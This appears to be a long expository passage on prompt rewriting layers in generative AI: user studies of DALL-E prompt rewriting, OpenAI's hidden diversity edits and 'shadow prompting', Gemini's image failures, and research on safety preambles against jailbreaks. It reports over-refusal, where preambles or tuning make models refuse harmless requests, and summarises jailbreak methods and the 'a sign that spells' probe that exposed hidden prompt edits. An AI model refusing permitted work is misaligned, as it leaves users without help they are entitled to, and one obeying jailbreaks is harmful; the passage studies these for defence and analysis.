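In image editing, the rewriter receives the picture as well as the user's request, but it can still misread the request. When a user asked to extract a motorcycle from a photograph, a small untrained model rewrote the request as an instruction to remove the motorcycle and keep the driveway. When asked to remove a tiger from the water, it added an instruction to keep the tiger's face and fur pattern intact.

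Whether rewriting helped also depended on the type of edit. Without rewriting, FLUX.2-klein-4B scored 1.94 on extracting objects, while the best scores for other edits were close to 5. A single rewrite by Gemini raised the extraction score to 3.82. The word "extract" doesn't specify what should replace the background, and in several of the researchers' examples, a trained rewriter specified clean white. When an untrained small model had to rewrite every instruction in several steps, the extraction score rose from 1.94 to 3.58, but the score for edits to a person's or animal's action fell from 4.69 to 4.31. Huang and colleagues let their router leave instructions unchanged to avoid losses like this.

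### An experiment with exact targets

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on people who knew exactly what they wanted. In December 2023, they recruited 2,059 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Each participant tried to make an image generator reproduce a target image, chosen at random from a set of 15. The targets came from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography.

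Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4 for finishing and another $8 if their best image ranked in the top 20%. The researchers excluded people who submitted too few prompts, entered the same prompt five or more times in a row, or skipped the final survey. This left 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three conditions:

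- DALL-E 2, which received the prompts as typed.
- DALL-E 3 with its default rewriting by GPT-4.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompts unchanged. Some rewriting still took place, but it was less frequent and less extensive.

Participants did not know which model they were using or that anything might alter their prompts. They could see the target beside their earlier attempts, but the generator processed each prompt independently.

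The researchers used CLIP to measure how similar each generated image was to the target image. CLIP is a neural network that converts images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar content. The score was the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. They averaged the scores of ten images for each prompt. DreamSim, a second measure that is closer to human judgments of similarity, led to the same conclusions.

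With rewriting mostly suppressed, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a fairly small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. The better model was one possible reason, but DALL-E 3 users also wrote differently. Their prompts were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably not just filler. They were also more likely to refine an earlier prompt rather than start again.

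To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues reran the prompts on both models a few weeks later. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, which means the change of model alone accounts for 51% of the improvement. Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users scored another 0.0079 higher on DALL-E 3. This remaining 49% came from users adapting their prompts to the model. On DALL-E 2, the newer prompts had no significant advantage, so the adaptation helped only with a model that could use the extra detail.

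The 49% figure is uncertain. The p-value for the adaptation effect was 0.024, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so people's own adaptation may have supplied much less than half of the improvement or considerably more.

The group with default rewriting scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group. Rewriting had erased 58% of the improvement (confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The true share erased may be higher than 58%, because the comparison group's prompts also went through some rewriting.

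GPT-4's additions could have caused this by making each image less like the target. They could also have made it harder for users to learn from mistakes, since a user who changed one word could not know what else had changed in the prompt. The comparison between groups does not separate these two effects.

### Why the same rewriting helped in one test and hurt in another

GPT-4 also rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 on DrawBench, where the results improved. The main difference is that many pictures can satisfy a DrawBench prompt. Almost any bird in almost any field will do for "A bird scaring a scarecrow", and GPT-V had instructions to ignore objects that the prompt did not mention. In the copying task, only one picture was right, so a sunset that GPT-4 invented would usually worsen the score.

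In information theory, the mutual information I(T; u) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing the request u reduces uncertainty about the target T. If a rewriter sees only u, everything in the revised prompt p comes from u, the rewriter's general knowledge or chance. Therefore, p adds no information about T once u is known, written I(T; p | u) = 0.

There are two ways to break down the information that u and p provide together:

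I(T; u, p) = I(T; u) + I(T; p | u) = I(T; u)

I(T; u, p) = I(T; p) + I(T; u | p) ≥ I(T; p)

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. Together, the two lines give

I(T; p) ≤ I(T; u).

This result, the data processing inequality, means that no rewriter, however capable, can put more information about this user's target into the prompt than the user's request contained.

The inequality limits only information, so rewriting can still improve quality in two ways. It can restate what u already contains in a form the model handles better, which probably explains many of the gains in *PromptEnhancer*. It can also add likely defaults. Suppose 70% of people who ask for "a picture of a kettle" want a steel one, while 10% each want black, white or red. An image model that picks among the four at random will be right 25% of the time. A rewriter that always adds "steel" raises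 this to 70%, although the new prompt contains no information about which kettle a particular user wants.

The rewriter raises the average chance of success by 45 percentage points, but not for everyone. Users who want steel go from a 25% chance to 100%, while the other three in ten go from 25% to zero, which breaks the do-no-harm rule.

Defaults help less when the request is exact. If the user types "a picture of a red kettle with a black handle", the colours are already settled, and the rewriter can only repeat them, lose them or add something else. Errors also do more harm, because u contains more information about T that the rewriter can lose. This fits Huang and colleagues' results for Gemini, which helped on short prompts and hurt on long ones. But length is only a rough guide to exactness, since a long prompt can leave the main point unclear and a short one, such as "a plain white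 square", can specify almost everything.

Clarifying questions are different, because they bring in new information. If the wrapper asks what colour the kettle should be and the user gives an answer a, then

I(T; u, a) = I(T; u) + I(T; a | u).

The last term is positive whenever the answer gives information about T that the request did not. In the kettle example, one truthful answer raises the success rate to 100%. But answering takes the user time, so asking makes most sense when a wrong guess would waste a lot of work, as in deep research.

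A wrapper can also find information without asking the user. If W uses context c, the limit becomes I(T; u, c). Added context can raise the limit, but rewriting alone can't, even if it makes the prompt longer. For example, Larkfield's order record shows which kettle the customer means by "my kettle", and no rewording of her message could supply this.

Participants in Jahani and colleagues' study supplied new information each time they tried again, because they could compare the generated picture with the target and describe what was missing. GPT-4 was given neither picture, so its changes could correct those differences only by luck.

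Research on fixed prompts shows a similar, though not identical, pattern. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise simple task instructions and measured its accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Asking it to rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning produced no significant gain on any of the three datasets. Asking it to improve the instructions raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. Methods that also gave it feedback on earlier answers did better than this on the logic puzzles and the arithmetic.

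However, accuracy didn't drop significantly when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong reference answers. They suggest that the feedback mostly led to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer within the length limit. The improved instructions rarely contained lessons from any one question. The model may still produce this kind of advice when the reference answers are wrong, because it can draw on the tasks themselves and the flaws in its own answers.

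### Whether stronger models need less help

A stronger model might understand a badly worded request without a rewriter. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested this with two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025). They applied three optimisation methods, including Cheng and colleagues' rewriter, to four tasks: rating the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles, summarising chats and simplifying sentences.

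The average relative gains were about 1% for DeepSeek V3 and between 1% and 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rise in accuracy from 56.0% to 56.6% counts as a relative gain of about 1%. Each classification test had 500 examples, so that rise is three more correct answers. Cheng and colleagues' rewriter slightly lowered both models' accuracy on news articles.

Zhou and colleagues studied the effect of size more directly by applying one of the methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the gain fell from 12% for the smallest model to 5.9% for the largest. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, gained 1.1%. The researchers suggest that small models benefit from cues, such as the words "news article", that larger models don't need.

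The tasks may also explain the small gains. An instruction to sort a text into one of four named categories is already nearly complete, so optimisation can add little. Zhou and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Other results show no steady decline. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of the Llama 2 chat models, the margin was 17.4 points with 7 billion parameters, 18.1 with 13 billion and 16.8 with 70 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model with rewriting beat the 70-billion-parameter model without it by 11.9 points.

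The most striking exception involved medical questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, trained a rewriter on answers from the small model Llama 3 8B and then used it with six models. On one measure, the share of essential facts that each answer covered, GPT-4o, the strongest of the six, improved most, from 51.7% to 62.5%. Llama 3 8B itself improved only from 45.7% to 46.0%.

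In one example, a user asked how to know "if it's a canker sore versus herpes". The rewriter turned this into a question about distinguishing the two by their symptoms and characteristics. Llama 3 8B's answer then covered three of six essential facts instead of two, and it no longer contradicted any. The rewrite added almost no information, so the change in wording seems to have improved the answer.

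This test had only 50 questions, so the result for GPT-4o needs confirmation. The same method raised GPT-4o's overall score only from 86.3 to 86.4 out of 100 on TruthfulQA, a larger test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. An untrained version of the rewriter lowered the TruthfulQA score for five of the six models, including GPT-4o.

Huang and colleagues' 2026 results offer some support for the idea that better image generators benefit less from prompt rewriting. With the trained Qwen3 rewriter, the model with the lowest starting score on short prompts gained 14.3 points, and the one with the highest gained 4.0. But two models that both started at about 74.9 gained 10.5 and 5.5 points, so a model's starting score is a poor guide to how much it will benefit.

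Under a formula from Jahani and colleagues, a better model could require either more or less effort from users. They set output quality to 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort that goes into the prompt. If each unit of effort lowers the user's payoff by k, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). This amount rises with θ while θs is below about 2.7 times k and falls above that, although the researchers write that it rises.

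Above that point, the model is good enough that more effort adds little, so the best amount of effort falls. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, for example, the best amount rises from 2.7 units at θ = 0.15 to 3.7 at θ = 0.27, then falls to 2.4 at θ = 0.9. The formula can therefore describe both people writing longer prompts for DALL-E 3 than for DALL-E 2 and people writing shorter prompts for a much better model.

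A more capable model could clear up wording and choose sensible defaults itself, so it might not need a separate rewriter for those tasks. But even a much stronger model would lack details missing from the request. It would have to ask what colour kettle the user wants, for example, or rely on the wrapper to find out.

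## How safety rules are written into the translation layer

Companies built translation layers to get better pictures by adding details, such as a sunset, to users' prompts. The same layers could also apply policy, for example by adding a person's ethnicity or removing a politician's name. Image generators are the best-documented case. Users exposed the first hidden edits with a simple trick, and OpenAI later published a fairly detailed account of its rules and their faults.

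### The words added to DALL-E 2 prompts

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. When a prompt didn't specify a person's appearance, the model tended to draw the same kind of person. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) cites a test by researchers at Hugging Face and Leipzig University in which prompts such as "CEO" and "Director" produced people who looked white and male 97% of the time.

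On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a remedy in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. A "new technique" would make images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", but did not explain what the technique altered. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but the company did not publish the underlying figures. A second announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta*, repeated the description with "CEO" as the example.

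A Twitter user, Andy Baio, worked out the answer the same day. He gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". He concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts. An added word would normally describe the person in the picture, but after "a sign that spells" it completes the phrase, so the model writes it on the sign.

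New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results. His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". Image models of that period rarely drew readable words unless the prompt contained them, so the word was unlikely to have appeared by chance. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

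The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate. Suppose the model alone draws a white man with probability q, the layer edits a share s of the prompts, and the added words call for a white man with probability w. If the model follows the added words, the share of white men in the images is

(1 − s)q + sw.

With q = 0.97 and invented values of 0.5 for s and 0.1 for w, the share falls from 97% to 53.5%. The model is unchanged, and any prompt that the layer misses still produces a white man 97% of the time.

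Offert and Phan centred their criticism on this in the first version of *A Sign That Spells* (2022), writing that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". They described the mechanism accurately. OpenAI had not claimed to have retrained the model, but few readers would have understood from the phrase "at the system level" that the company was adding words to their requests.

### Rules inside the DALL-E 3 rewriter

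DALL-E 3 needed long prompts because of how it was trained, so when OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in October 2023, GPT-4 rewrote what users typed. OpenAI also used this step to apply its policies. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the rewriter had to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically and give people specific attributes. OpenAI put these rules in ChatGPT's system prompt, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. A language model therefore had to interpret the rules again for each request.

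The rewriter was one of several controls. OpenAI filtered the most explicit images out of the training data. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt, classifiers and lists of blocked terms could stop a request, and another classifier could block the finished image. These blocks usually end in a refusal or a missing picture, which the user notices. Rewriting lets the request continue in a changed form, so an innocent user is less likely to be blocked but may not realise that a rule applied.

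In one test prompt, the rewriter changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii" and kept his floral shirt and ukulele. It also replaced LeBron James with a professional basketball player and Nelson Mandela with "a well-respected elderly black politician". OpenAI presents these as cases where an early version of DALL-E 3 still drew the public figure after the rewriter had removed the name. The early version sometimes drew public figures even for requests as vague as "a famous pop-star".

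OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier that checks finished images for public figures. On 500 synthetic prompts asking for public figures, the share of images that showed one fell from 2.5% to zero. Of 500 harder prompts from an early user trial, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component blocked 29.0%, and 0.7% still produced an image of a public figure. The other 36.5% produced images without one. OpenAI tested all the controls together, so these figures don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

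The rule for brands works similarly. For example, a request for one company's cola could become a request for "a can of cola". OpenAI reports no results for this rule and warns that the model may still draw a brand when a common object is closely associated with it.

The third rule continued the work begun with DALL-E 2. In the early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more diverse people when a request didn't specify their appearance. OpenAI calls this "grounding" a prompt, which means specifying details that DALL-E 3 would otherwise fill in from its own associations.

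Those associations can spread from one person in an image to another. In one example, a prompt described a female violinist beside a male guitarist, without giving her ethnicity. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect. A layer meant to control how people look may therefore have to describe everyone in the scene.

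OpenAI also scored several versions of the layer on how well they followed its guidelines for describing people (see table). It tried tuning the system prompt, which contains ChatGPT's instructions, and adding a second rewriter that edited ChatGPT's prompt before DALL-E 3 received it.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
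|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (used at launch) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with only the tuned instructions, citing trade-offs between latency (the delay before the user gets a result), performance and user experience. A second rewriter adds delay because it is another model that must finish before the image model can start. OpenAI published no measurements of this delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

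Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the best version's 16.3-point gain. Adding either second rewriter raised it by more than 10 points, whether or not OpenAI had tuned the instructions. GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, scored highest after further training for this task, but its 1.8-point lead could be due to chance.

The scores combine accuracy on several smaller tasks. OpenAI cautions that they are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 does not mean the layer handled 64% of users' requests correctly. The company doesn't say how many prompts it used or how it weighted the tasks.

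OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce new biases and conflict with a user's preferences. Early versions of the rewriter often added unnecessary detail. For example, one expanded a prompt about tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes to include two human spectators, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles.

Adding even one word to a prompt could change more of the picture than intended. OpenAI compared pictures from two nearly identical prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park. Adding "Japanese" changed the man's ethnicity, as expected, but also the blurred scenery behind him.

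### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024, using the model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced images of a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. Other users posted images of a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Gemini also often did not fulfil requests for images of white people, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

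It is unclear how common these results were. A reporter for The Washington Post asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer and several other people, and it drew white people. This was before Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February.

The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

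The first fault fits the Founding Fathers images. The second, Raghavan said, was that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. The following week, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures.

Google did not say how the tuning worked. Raghavan mentioned neither a rewriter nor added words in his post, and the company declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. "Tuning" often means further training of a model, but OpenAI used "tuned" for the edited system prompt in its DALL-E 3 tests, so Google could have meant either.

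Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. Google might have been adding terms to users' prompts, turning "portrait of a chef" into a request for an Indigenous chef. Or it might have generated more images than it displayed, perhaps ten, and shown the four with the darkest skin tones.

The second mechanism would be unlikely to produce the Founding Fathers pictures by itself, because ranking can only choose among pictures the model has already drawn. If 5% of the model's Founding Fathers were not white without any edits to the prompt, and each picture were independent, the chance that at least four of ten pictures would show a man who is not white would be about one in a thousand. Users tend to share the strangest results, so a rare event could still have gone viral. Adding words to the prompt would make such pictures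 much more likely, but so would further training of the image model.

Some journalists reported hidden prompt edits as fact. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the failure to the chatbot's rewriting of prompts, and a radio report carried by LAist described "secret code" that Google placed into every image request. Both accounts are consistent with the pictures and with what OpenAI had confirmed about its own products. Google's public explanation supports only the narrower claim that it had tuned the feature for diversity and had missed cases where that tuning should not apply.

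Exceptions are difficult for any rule like this one. OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2 applied when a prompt did not specify race or gender. The phrase "a Founding Father of America" states neither explicitly, so a simple check would treat it like "a firefighter". To handle it correctly, the layer has to recognise that the phrase refers to a small group of known people.

Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. He thought Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

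### Why companies edit prompts

An operator can change the translation layer much faster than it can change the model. When OpenAI's early trial produced mostly images of young white women, the company could change ChatGPT's instructions instead of DALL-E 3's weights. The Washington Post notes that rules of this kind cost less than filtering the billions of captioned images in a training set or training the model further. They are also easier to withdraw if they go wrong.

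Mitchell argues that companies should curate their training data well from the start instead of correcting the results afterwards. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2 was "a sticking plaster" that left the social causes of the bias untouched. A better dataset would help every user of the model, including those whose wrapper has no safety rules.

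But changing the data has side effects too. OpenAI's filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and relied more on specific ones, partly to reduce this bias. Even perfectly balanced data would leave some choices open. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) points out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need different mixtures of people.

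The translation layer is well suited to making such choices because it handles each request separately and can prepare several different prompts for it. Platformer argues that a chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it or what they expect, so showing varied pictures makes it more likely that one will suit the user.

In the kettle example, variety helps when there are four pictures but lowers the average success rate when there is only one. Four steel kettles satisfy only the 70% of users who want steel, while one kettle of each kind satisfies everyone. With a single picture, always showing steel succeeds 70% of the time. Choosing the kettle at random in proportion to demand, with a 10% chance for each of the other three colours, succeeds 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time. The success rate rises from zero to 10% for users who don't want steel, but falls from 100% to 70% for those who do.

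A rule for depicting people is meant to keep the pictures as a group from misleading viewers, as well as to match what each user has in mind. If a million people ask for a picture of a CEO, nearly all of them may accept a white man, but together the pictures give a false impression of who runs companies. Checking each picture only against its own request would not reveal this problem. The company therefore has to make a policy decision about how much to change individual pictures to correct the overall impression.

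### Shadow prompting and the revised prompt

Users cannot easily object to such a policy if they don't know it affected their request. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher who studies AI-generated images, named this practice "shadow prompting" in *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* (2023). He compares it to shadow banning on social media, where a platform lets someone keep posting but hides the posts from others. In shadow prompting, a user can type a request that breaks the rules, but the words never reach the model. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called the rewriter a stealth moderation system.

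Salvaggio accepts that some edits are harmless or useful and that secrecy makes the rules harder to evade. But he worries that secrecy also hides mistakes and leaves the company alone to decide what needs changing. For example, OpenAI instructed DALL-E 3 not to create anything "offensive", without specifying to whom. Secrecy also makes work harder for independent researchers, who often study closed systems by varying a prompt and comparing the results. If the wrapper changes the prompt in an unknown way, they can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from the edit.

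He asks companies to disclose when they edit prompts, to edit them sparingly and to give independent researchers access to data. Several wrappers partly meet the first request by returning the revised prompt with the image. By December 2023, users of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT could read it too. Offert and Phan tried the old trick of asking for a photorealistic lawyer holding a sign that spelled an empty pair of quotation marks. It no longer worked, but the interface showed that ChatGPT had asked for a "young East Asian male lawyer" with "a blank white sign".

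Baum and Villasenor used revised prompts in this way in March and April 2024. When they asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people", the revised prompt included the words "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity of skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", the rewriter added nothing about diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it. The rule seemed to depend on the words "a group of", and users could not have guessed this from OpenAI's description.

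Their most informative test was "a successful person". All 20 pictures showed what appeared to be a young white man in Western business dress. None of the 20 revised prompts specified ethnicity, gender or age, so those features came from the image model. The rewriter also added stereotypes. The prompt they print as typical included a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office with a view of the skyline.

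The pictures alone could have shown Baum and Villasenor that the output was biased, but they needed the revised prompts to tell which part of the system was responsible. The test also revealed a gap in the policy, because the layer added neither race nor gender to "a successful person", although that phrase leaves both open just as "CEO" does. Twenty pictures from one product cannot show how often this happened elsewhere.

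A user who reads a revised prompt sees the result of a rule but not the rule itself. In the lawyer's case, the user can guess that "East Asian" came from a policy on diversity, but "young" might come from the same policy or just be a detail added to make the picture more vivid. If the edit removes something, the user has to compare the revised prompt with the original to notice. Rules that choose attributes at random are even harder to identify, because each revised prompt shows only one of the possible choices.

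Showing users the revised prompt also doesn't give them control over it. They usually see it after the image has been generated, and a corrected request goes through the same rewriter again. An option to edit the revised prompt before generation, like the one in Google's web console, lets the user fix a mistaken attribute or delete an unwanted spectator. An operator might reasonably prevent users from changing some rules, such as the one that removes public figures' names, but let them override the rewriter's guesses about what they want.

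Some interventions can't be detected by reading the revised prompt. When DALL-E 3's classifier detected a sexually suggestive image, OpenAI's software could resubmit the same prompt with a special flag. The flag made the image generator use the classifier to steer the new image away from whatever had triggered the classifier the first time.

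## How much protection safety rules in the layer give

When a wrapper removes a politician's name from a prompt, the model can still draw the politician. Safety rules in the translation layer can therefore seem superficial. Defining "superficial" makes that claim easier to test.

### A test for superficial protection

A safety measure is superficial if the system relies on it and it has a gap. The system relies on the measure if the underlying model would still produce the harmful output without it. A gap is a way to reach the model where the measure is absent, is overridden, or fails to recognize a harmful request.

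In the earlier notation, let W′ be the translation layer W without the safety measure. Safety relies on the measure if M(W′(u, c)) is harmful reasonably often for some harmful requests u. There is a gap if people can still get such outputs while the measure is in place somewhere.

How much a safety rule matters depends on what data the wrapper puts in the prompt. Larkfield tells its model not to discuss other customers. If the wrapper only ever adds the logged-in customer's own order, the model has no other customer's details to disclose, so it makes no difference whether a customer can get the model to ignore the rule. If the wrapper instead added all of the day's orders, the rule would be the only protection, and a customer who got the model to ignore it could see other people's addresses.

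A superficial measure can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a model answers half of all harmful requests, and a measure stops 90% of those answers, so 5% of harmful requests succeed. If one harmful request in twenty bypasses the measure, the success rate rises to 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.25%. If everyone making harmful requests learns how to bypass it, the rate rises to 50%. The measure's value therefore depends on how hard the bypass is to find and how determined people are to find it.

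### What safety preambles do to text models

The simplest measure in text products is a safety preamble, a few sentences the wrapper adds to the prompt to instruct the model to behave safely. Researchers often test preambles against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placing a reminder to be responsible before and after the user's message. They combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with ten harmful instructions, such as requests for fake news or deceptive emails. The reminders reduced the share of successful attacks from 67.2% to 19.3% for GPT-3.5, from 20.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4, and from 14.2% to 5.0% for Llama 2.

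The exception was Vicuna, whose developers had not emphasised safety in training. Its rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder can only invoke values the model already learned in training. If so, a preamble gives the least protection to models with little safety training, which need it most.

The defence's designers also wrote two attacks that told the model to ignore any instructions outside the user's text. The reminders generally still worked, but two attacks written by the designers themselves are a mild test. The reminders were less effective against an attack that used several steps, including a fake reply in which ChatGPT appeared to accept its new role. They reduced that attack's success rate at extracting common email addresses only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

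*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) tested self-reminders on two later versions of ChatGPT and found smaller but still large effects. The average success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 66.4% to 28.1% on one version and from 52.1% to 20.2% on the other. The paper's own defence, goal prioritization, lowered it to 3.6% on both.

Preambles could work by helping a model recognise harm or by making it refuse more often. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that shared verbs and had similar lengths. For example, one harmful question was how to construct a false story to deceive people, and its harmless counterpart was how to construct a sturdy bridge. They gave the questions to eight small open models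 and examined each model's internal activity just before it answered.

The models' internal activity already separated harmful questions from harmless ones without a preamble, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. Preambles shifted the activity for both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal. The table shows the effect on the answers with the official Llama 2 preamble, based on 20 sampled answers to each question.

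| Model | Harmful questions answered, no preamble | Harmful questions answered, with preamble | Harmless questions refused, no preamble | Harmless questions refused, with preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Code Llama Instruct | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Orca 2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
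| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

The first two models had undergone extensive safety training, so the preamble prevented few or no harmful answers to these plain questions, and it made the models refuse at least 14 more harmless questions out of 100. For the other six, it prevented many harmful answers and led to one to seven extra refusals of harmless questions. The wording also mattered, since Mistral Instruct 0.1 still answered 55% of the harmful questions when given a shortened version of the preamble.

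These results seem to conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, who found that a preamble helped Vicuna least. The jailbreaks probably explain the difference. A preamble may be enough to make a lightly trained model refuse a plain request but not enough to withstand a prompt designed to undo it. A well-trained model hardly needs the preamble for plain requests but benefits from it under attack.

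Zheng and colleagues also trained a preamble to make models more likely to refuse harmful questions and less likely to refuse harmless ones. It consists of lists of numbers fed directly into the model, rather than words. With this preamble, models answered 1.4% of the harmful instructions in the AdvBench dataset, compared with 10.3% with the original Llama 2 preamble. A company that rents a model through an ordinary text API could not use this method, which requires access to the model's internal activity.

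### Refusing more often or judging better

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

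d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The readiness to refuse is a separate quantity, called the criterion.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. If a preamble raises the refusal rate for harmful requests to 95% by changing only the criterion, d′ stays the same and the refusal rate for harmless requests rises to about 32%. The preamble then prevents three quarters of the harmful answers but more than triples the number of wrongful refusals.

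The study compared system prompts while keeping the user's request fixed. Changing the prompt had larger and more consistent effects on the criterion than on discriminability, which differed substantially between models. An operator who wants fewer errors of both kinds may therefore gain more from choosing a better model than from rewording the system prompt. The operator could also have the model ask a question or help with the safe part of a request instead of refusing outright. It is not yet known whether a single prompt can both produce a suitable criterion and encourage these alternatives.

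The number of legitimate requests that extra caution blocks depends on what users ask. Zheng and colleagues chose clearly harmless questions, which most of their models still answered after becoming more cautious. But a pharmacy's customers might ask about overdoses every day, and the same preamble could block many more legitimate requests there.

### Preambles in longer prompts

Newer small models also benefit from preambles. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied six known jailbreak methods to the instructions in AdvBench. One preamble described the model as a safe assistant, and another defined the model's task as giving safe answers. Without a preamble or a jailbreak, six of the eight models tested gave safe answers more than 94% of the time.

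Under attack, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered safely 75.6% of the time without a preamble, 98.8% with the role description and 93.1% with the task description. With reasoning mode on, these figures fell to 52.0%, 90.8% and 77.4%. Both preambles helped all five models compared, on AdvBench and on a second benchmark, HarmBench. However, nobody adapted the attacks to the preambles.

A wrapper's prompt usually contains much more than a preamble, so Wang and colleagues added three example exchanges to imitate one. For Qwen-7B-Chat with the task description, harmless examples, such as a question about the capital of France, lowered the share of safe answers from 96.5% to 75.3%, below the 79.0% it achieved with no preamble. They suggest that the examples drew attention away from the safety instruction. But the same examples raised Qwen3-8B's share from 93.1% to 97.8%, so the effect is hard to predict.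 An operator who tests a preamble alone may learn little about how it works in the finished prompt.

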